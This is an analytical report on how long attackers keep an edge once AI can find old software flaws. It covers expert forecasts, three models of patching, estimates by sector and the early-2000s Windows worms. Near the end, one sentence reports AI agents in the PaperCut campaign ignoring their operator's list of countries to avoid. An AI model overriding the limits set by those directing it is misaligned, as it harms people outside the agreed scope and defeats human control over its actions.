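Chauvin gives the clearest dates, predicting "a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027" followed by a lasting advantage for defenders. He expects AI to let defenders search nearly all of the world's code, leaving attackers few flaws that only they know about. He blames slow patching for the rough transition, which is hard to reconcile with an end in 2027 because he also writes that many devices rarely or never get updates. The dates make more sense as a forecast for software that people keep up to date.

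Others expected a longer wait. Otto (2026) interviewed several security executives in March for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, predicted upheaval for "at least two to three years", which means until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, saw "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", though he has since founded an AI security company and so has a reason to sound alarmed. Stamos, at least, did not overestimate how fast the technology would advance. He thought AI might need another six months or a year to write exploits that defeat the protections in modern computers, but less than two weeks later Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had chained four flaws to break out of a web browser's sandbox, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber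 Landscape* (IAPS, 2026), a policy paper from a US think tank.

Stamos also described a case in which the window stays open indefinitely. Each generation of models might find hundreds more flaws in the same basic software. Nothing written in memory-unsafe languages would then be really secure, and people would have to rebuild it. "And nobody is doing that," he said.

Several widely quoted dates mark when the defenders' head start ends and the attackers' advantage begins, so the length of that advantage has to be counted from them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" and that defenders had roughly that long to fix the flaws Mythos Preview had found. IAPS expected adversaries to reach Mythos Preview's level by November 2026 or sooner.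 Defenders had not finished fixing the flaws when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out that month.

Official bodies expect a difficult transition, possibly followed by better security, but give no dates. Computer Weekly quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, as expecting a "forced correction" in which organisations have to deal with years of neglected software and install a "patch wave" of updates. According to The Record, the agency also warned that some old technology may no longer be viable. Its head, Richard Horne, thinks the long-term effect could be positive if suppliers use the new tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. The companies that build the models make similar forecasts. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza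 (2026) predicts that code will end up harder to exploit than ever but calls the transition "a critical window of risk". Anthropic, as quoted on the link blog skybrian, expects defence to dominate in the long run after a "fraught" transitional period.

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, describes four overlapping phases of defence, also without dates. In the last, organisations use AI to find and patch flaws in their suppliers' products without waiting for the supplier. That would most help owners of equipment that suppliers no longer support. Schneier, Adkins and Evron ask who would be liable for a faulty patch, and they call all four phases speculation.

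The most sceptical account is Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*. It argues that rapid change favours attackers, because defenders have to test every change while attackers can discard attempts that fail. This lasts until things settle down, which it says "is not guaranteed to happen".

### Three mathematical models

Three papers formally model the contest between attackers and defenders. None includes a supply of old flaws that runs out, so none predicts when the attackers' advantage ends, but they show which stages matter most.

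Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, treat each flaw as a race that starts when it becomes public:

share of systems exploitable = share of flaws with an exploit × share of systems without the patch

They fitted the first factor to ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits, and found that BUSBY's exploits followed almost the same timeline. The second factor combines the time to write a patch with the time to install it. They took the half-life for installation, about 100 days, from Nappa and colleagues' desktop data. Every input in this part of the paper is a measurement, but all of them predate AI tools. The model covers only the 22% of flaws that became public before a patch existed.

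With these inputs, 41% of systems are exploitable 55 days after publication, which is the peak, and 8.5% still are after a year. Running the same formulas with one delay changed at a time gives the other two rows of this table:

| Change | Peak share of systems exploitable | Share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 8.5% |
| Every patch ready at once | 36% | 6% |
| Patches installed five times as fast | 28% | under 1% |

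Installing patches faster helps much more than writing them faster, as Lohn and Jackson concluded. The difference grows when AI writes exploits immediately. If the exploit and the patch both exist on the first day, 68% of systems are still exploitable 55 days later at the old installation speed, compared with 15% at five times that speed.

The 41% is too high for an average flaw. Under the fitted curve, almost 80% of flaws have exploits after about a year, while VulnCheck tracked exploit code for about 10,500 of the roughly 48,000 flaws published in 2025. Faster patch writing is also worth more now than the paper's data suggest. In that data, developers who hadn't finished a patch by the day of publication released half of those patches within ten days. Open-source projects now have backlogs, so the writing stage matters far more than it did in 2022.

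Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, published in April, treat open flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. Defenders work at a fixed rate, while attackers succeed more often the more flaws are open. In one example, five new flaws arrive in each unit of time and defenders can patch half that number. AI then makes one or both sides four times as fast, and the arrival of flaws speeds up as well:

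| Who uses AI | New flaws per unit of time | Successful exploits per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 2.06 |
| Both sides | 20 | 8.24 |
| Attackers only | 20 | 13.23 |

When both sides speed up equally, attackers still exploit 41% of the flaws, but they succeed four times as often because there are four times as many flaws. The inputs are invented, and the results aren't quite consistent with the model's own rules. If 20 flaws arrive and defenders can patch only 2.5, attackers must eventually exploit at least 17.5, but the reported figure is 13.23. The corresponding minimums for the other two rows are 2.5 and 10. The corrected figures show the same pattern, but AI for attackers alone looks slightly worse, with successful exploits rising sevenfold instead of about sixfold.

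The model assumes the fourfold rise in new flaws is permanent. If the rise is the temporary surge that the stock equation predicts, the second row describes the middle of the window, not its end.

The paper's measurements are of repair times. Yun and colleagues followed 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects from December 2016 to May 2024 and found that repair times were heavy-tailed, meaning that very long delays were much more common than an exponential curve predicts. They prove that such delays make a backlog persist long after the burst of reports that caused it. An estimate that uses exponential curves will therefore understate how long the last flaws take to fix.

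Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, published in October, add attackers who attract other attackers, for example by sharing an exploit. For each unpatched flaw,

growth rate of attackers = rate at which each attacker attracts others − rate at which each one finishes and leaves

The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if this growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching rate. The spare patching rate is the number of flaws they can patch in a period minus the number of new ones. In the paper's example, the growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the spare patching rate is 0.20, and each flaw is attacked 34 times on average.

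Cosandal and colleagues then double the abilities of both sides. Attackers now attract others at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.4 but still leave at 0.25, so their growth rate rises to 0.55. Defenders' spare patching rate rises to an ample 1.20, but their discovery rate reaches only 0.50, which is below the attackers' growth rate. The average number of attacks becomes infinite because a few flaws that defenders take very long to find attract huge numbers of attackers.

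None of these inputs was measured, and the result depends on which rates AI changes. If attackers also finish and leave twice as fast, their growth rate is 0.30 and the same formula gives about seven attacks per flaw, far fewer than before. If programmers also create flaws twice as fast, the whole system runs at double speed and the average returns to 34. The average can become infinite only if attackers keep attracting others without limit, so this can't happen in the paper's second version, where interest in a flaw fades. An expert quoted by Golden Gate Institute describes that pattern in ransomware, where gangs all use an attractive new exploit at once and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks.

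The more durable result is that the slower of discovery and patching limits how fast defenders can fix vulnerabilities. With a fixed budget, defenders do best in this model when the two rates are equal. Faghani likewise finds that faster discovery is not enough if repair can't keep up. Of the three papers in this section, only Lohn and Jackson's separates writing a patch from installing it, and in many sectors installation is the slowest stage.

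### An estimate by sector

The estimate below is original arithmetic, not a published forecast. It adds three waits:

time to find 90% of the old flaws = 2.3 × T ÷ k

time to fix them

time until 90% of patchable systems have the fixes = 3.3 × H

T is the average code lifetime, k is the factor by which AI speeds up searching, and H is the patch half-life. The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, and the 3.3 is the number of halvings needed to reduce a quantity to a tenth. With T = 4 years and k = 10, searchers find 90% of the old flaws in 0.92 years.

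The 90% threshold is a stand-in for the real end of the window, because nobody can count the usable flaws that attackers hold. Raising it to 95% would lengthen the first and third waits by 30%.

The table gives a central value for each wait in years, with a plausible range in brackets:

| Wait | Browsers and cloud services | Firm with its own IT staff | Unsupported devices, replaced every 15 years |
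|---|---|---|---|
| Find 90% of old flaws | 0.9 (0.5–1.8) | 0.9 (0.5–1.8) | 0.9 (0.5–1.8) |
| Fix them | 0.25 (0.04–0.5) | 1.0 (0.5–3.6) | never |
| Update or replace 90% of systems | 0.06 (0.03–0.3) | 0.9 (0.1–1.8) | 13.5 (9–18) |
| Sum of central values | 1.2 | 2.8 | 14.4 |

The inputs vary in quality. Four years is close to the measured average code lifetime, but nobody has measured k, and the range in the first row comes from setting k to 5 and 20. The three months for repairing a browser is a guess, and it is longer than Mozilla took to fix the 271 flaws from Mythos Preview. The year allowed for a firm's suppliers is also a guess, and its upper limit of 3.6 years comes from the earlier hypothetical team that could fix 120 flaws a year.

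For installation, the browser figure assumes a half-life of a week, with a range of three to 30 days. The firm's figure uses Lohn and Jackson's 100 days, with a range from the 15.5 days that fit Qualys's data on exploited flaws to the about 200 days implied by Cyentia's. The devices get no patches, so their owners can only replace them. If owners replace an equal number each year, 90% of the old devices are gone after 13.5 years. The range covers working lives of 10 to 20 years.

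Adding up the stages overstates the window because they overlap. Developers start fixing the first flaws while searchers are still looking for the last ones, and users install the early patches long before the final ones exist. If each stage follows an exponential curve, the firm reaches 90% after about 2.2 years instead of 2.8, and the browser after about 1.1 instead of 1.2.

The wait is also longer because repair times are heavy-tailed, so the last flaws take longer to fix than the curves suggest, and because better models find flaws that earlier ones missed. If a new model arrived every six months and each found 45% as many flaws as the one before, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox, the number found by each model would take about a year and a half to fall to a tenth of the first model's total. That is longer than the 0.9 years in the table, though the 45% comes from only two searches.

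With these corrections, the attackers' advantage lasts roughly one to two years for browsers and cloud services, two to four for a firm with its own IT staff, and more than a decade for devices that nobody patches. Glasswing partners started searching with Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the advantage ends between spring 2027 and spring 2028 for browsers, between 2028 and 2030 for firms, and around 2040 for the devices. Chauvin's forecast matches the dates for browsers, and Stamos's is close to those for firms. Companies outside the programme that started searching later will also finish later.

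### Which stage matters most

For browsers and cloud services, the search for old flaws takes up about three quarters of the window. Halving the search speed adds almost a year, while cutting the patch half-life from a week to three days saves about two weeks. Browser and cloud companies therefore gain most from better discovery models, early access to them, and enough computing power to search all their code.

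A firm's wait depends about equally on all three stages if its suppliers are quick, but mostly on repair if they are slow. In the slow case, faster searching makes almost no difference. The team that can fix 120 flaws a year needs 3.1 years to clear its backlog when searching is five times as fast as before, 3.6 years at ten times and 3.8 at twenty. It has the same old flaws to fix in every case, so only more repair capacity would shorten the wait much.

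Firms control the last stage, installing patches. It takes seven weeks at the half-life that Qualys's customers achieve for exploited flaws. It takes 1.8 years at the typical pace in Cyentia's data, and attackers can study every patch during that time. Much of the difference between a two-year and a four-year window therefore depends on which suppliers a firm chose and how quickly its staff install patches.

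How long the oldest devices stay exposed depends mostly on how soon their owners replace them. Replacing them after ten years instead of fifteen would cut the last wait from 13.5 years to nine. Finding the flaws instantly would save less than one year, and it would also help attackers because these devices get no patches.

Patching some of the devices helps early on but hardly changes when the window ends. Suppose makers still support half of the devices, and those have a patch half-life of 13 months, similar to the earlier estimate for refrigeration controllers. Half of all the devices are then safe after two and a half years, compared with seven and a half if nobody can patch. The time until 90% are safe falls only from 13.5 years to 12.

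Even supported industrial equipment is unlikely to be patched much faster than this half-life suggests. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial systems, in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Almost half blamed a shortage of staff or skills, and almost half feared downtime.

Mitigation can shorten all these waits. A refrigeration controller becomes much safer as soon as its owner takes it off the internet, even if it runs until 2041.

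### The worms of 2001 to 2004

Microsoft Windows went through a comparable shock in the early 2000s. Many machines had recently gained permanent internet connections, and Windows accepted network traffic that most users did not need. Attackers began releasing worms that spread without anyone clicking on anything and broke into every vulnerable machine they could reach.

Code Red infected more than 350,000 web servers within a day in July 2001, about a month after Microsoft released a patch. Slammer reached most of the machines it could infect within ten minutes in January 2003, six months after the patch. Blaster appeared in August 2003, 26 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited, and Sasser appeared in April 2004, 17 days after the patch. Attackers were getting faster while most users still installed updates by hand, if at all.

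Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. The change reached ordinary users in August 2004, when Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. It switched on a firewall by default, pressed users to turn on automatic updates, and made memory errors harder to exploit. Service Pack 2 came just over three years after Code Red, and users then needed time to install it.

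Three years is in the middle of the range for a firm with its own IT staff, but one case can't confirm an estimate. The length depends on the dates chosen, and it would be longer if counted until most computers had the service pack. Windows was also easier to protect than today's mixture of software, because a single company controlled a product that most people used and could change its default settings for everyone at once. Nobody can do that for refrigeration controllers or for programs that companies write for themselves.

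People kept finding serious flaws in Windows for two decades after the worms stopped, but the firewall prevented a stranger's computer from reaching many of them. This suggests that the fastest way to end today's window may be to change default settings, so that a device refuses connections from the open internet unless its owner allows them.

Old machines remained exposed, as we would expect from the estimate. When the Zotob worm appeared in August 2005, it mainly hit Windows 2000, which did not have the new protections. Starting in late 2008, Conficker infected millions of computers through a flaw that had been patched about a month earlier, and WannaCry did the same kind of damage in 2017. As direct attacks over the network became harder, many attackers also turned to web browsers, documents and email attachments.

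### Whether the window ever closes

Programmers will keep introducing flaws, so the supply will never reach zero. But under the stock equation, new flaws keep the window open only if AI speeds up the introduction of flaws at least as much as the search for them.

A deeper objection is that old flaws may not run out either. The 2.3T/k formula assumes a fixed number of flaws that are all equally easy to find. Lohn and Jackson used a different curve, a power law, in which finds become rarer over time but never stop:

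flaws found per week = C × t^(−α)

C is roughly the number of flaws found in the first week, t is the number of weeks, and α measures how quickly flaws become harder to find. The total number found levels off if α is above 1 and grows forever if α is below 1. Simple fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4. For people reporting flaws to companies for rewards, α was about 0.4 and C about 6.

With the human values, searchers find about 97 flaws in the first year. If AI did a year's searching in about five weeks, they would find 416 in the first year, 220 in the second, 178 in the third and 140 in the fifth, which is still more than people find in the first year without AI. The share of flaws that are gone never reaches 90%, so the first wait in the estimate never ends.

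The human value of α probably overstates how long the supply of flaws lasts. Companies keep changing their software while people search it, so some later finds are newly introduced flaws. Rewards also attract new searchers with new methods, whereas the fuzzer data came from one method applied to one version. Lohn and Jackson accept that the number of flaws in a real program must be finite, but note that people had shown no sign of reaching the limit.

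A test from 2026 also shows no limit yet. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes how Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel with OpenAI models older than Mythos Preview. They found about 300 flaws at first, about 600 after improving how they organised the models' work, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious, and the team couldn't write reports fast enough to submit them all.

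Tony Anscombe, who wrote that account, nevertheless hopes that discoveries will peak and then calm will follow. AI could search all old software, after which only better models would find more vulnerabilities, and developers would use the same models to check new programs before release. Anscombe acknowledges that this optimism may be misplaced. Calm requires each new model to find substantially fewer vulnerabilities than the one before, as seems to have happened in Firefox, and developers to fix each batch before the next arrives. A browser maker can probably do that. A firm that needs 2.8 years to deal with one batch will see five or six new generations of models in that time, if they keep arriving every six months, so its separate windows will merge into one long period of exposure. That period will still end if the batches shrink, but later than estimated for a single batch.

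Golden Gate Institute lists several forces that work against attackers even if flaws remain plentiful. Each attack may lead defenders to notice a flaw and fix it, victims improve their security after a scare, and some attackers hold back because they fear arrest or retaliation. That fear may restrain attackers less when AI agents carry out the attacks. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the AI agents in the PaperCut campaign ignored their operator's list of 28 countries to avoid.

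Many break-ins involve no software flaw, so patching doesn't prevent them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) cites Verizon figures that attribute 20% of breaches to exploited flaws, 22% to stolen or misused passwords and 16% to phishing (fraudulent messages). Even in Verizon's 2026 report, exploited flaws were behind only 31% of breaches. The attackers' advantage in software flaws could therefore end while the number of break-ins keeps rising. Chauvin expects that AI-run intrusions "may remain a big problem for a long time" after the supply of flaws runs out.

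Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing shows how large the remaining problem could be. An attacker wants at least one employee to fall for a message before anyone reports it, so sending more messages helps only until the added risk of detection outweighs the added chance of a click. If 3% of recipients click, the attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI writes messages as convincing as those a skilled person tailors to one victim, 30% click, and nine messages give an 84% chance.

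If software also detects a quarter of the AI's messages, the chance only returns to 28%. The inputs are approximate, and Lohn and Jackson say the detection rate may be too optimistic. Installing every patch on the day of its release would not change any of these figures.
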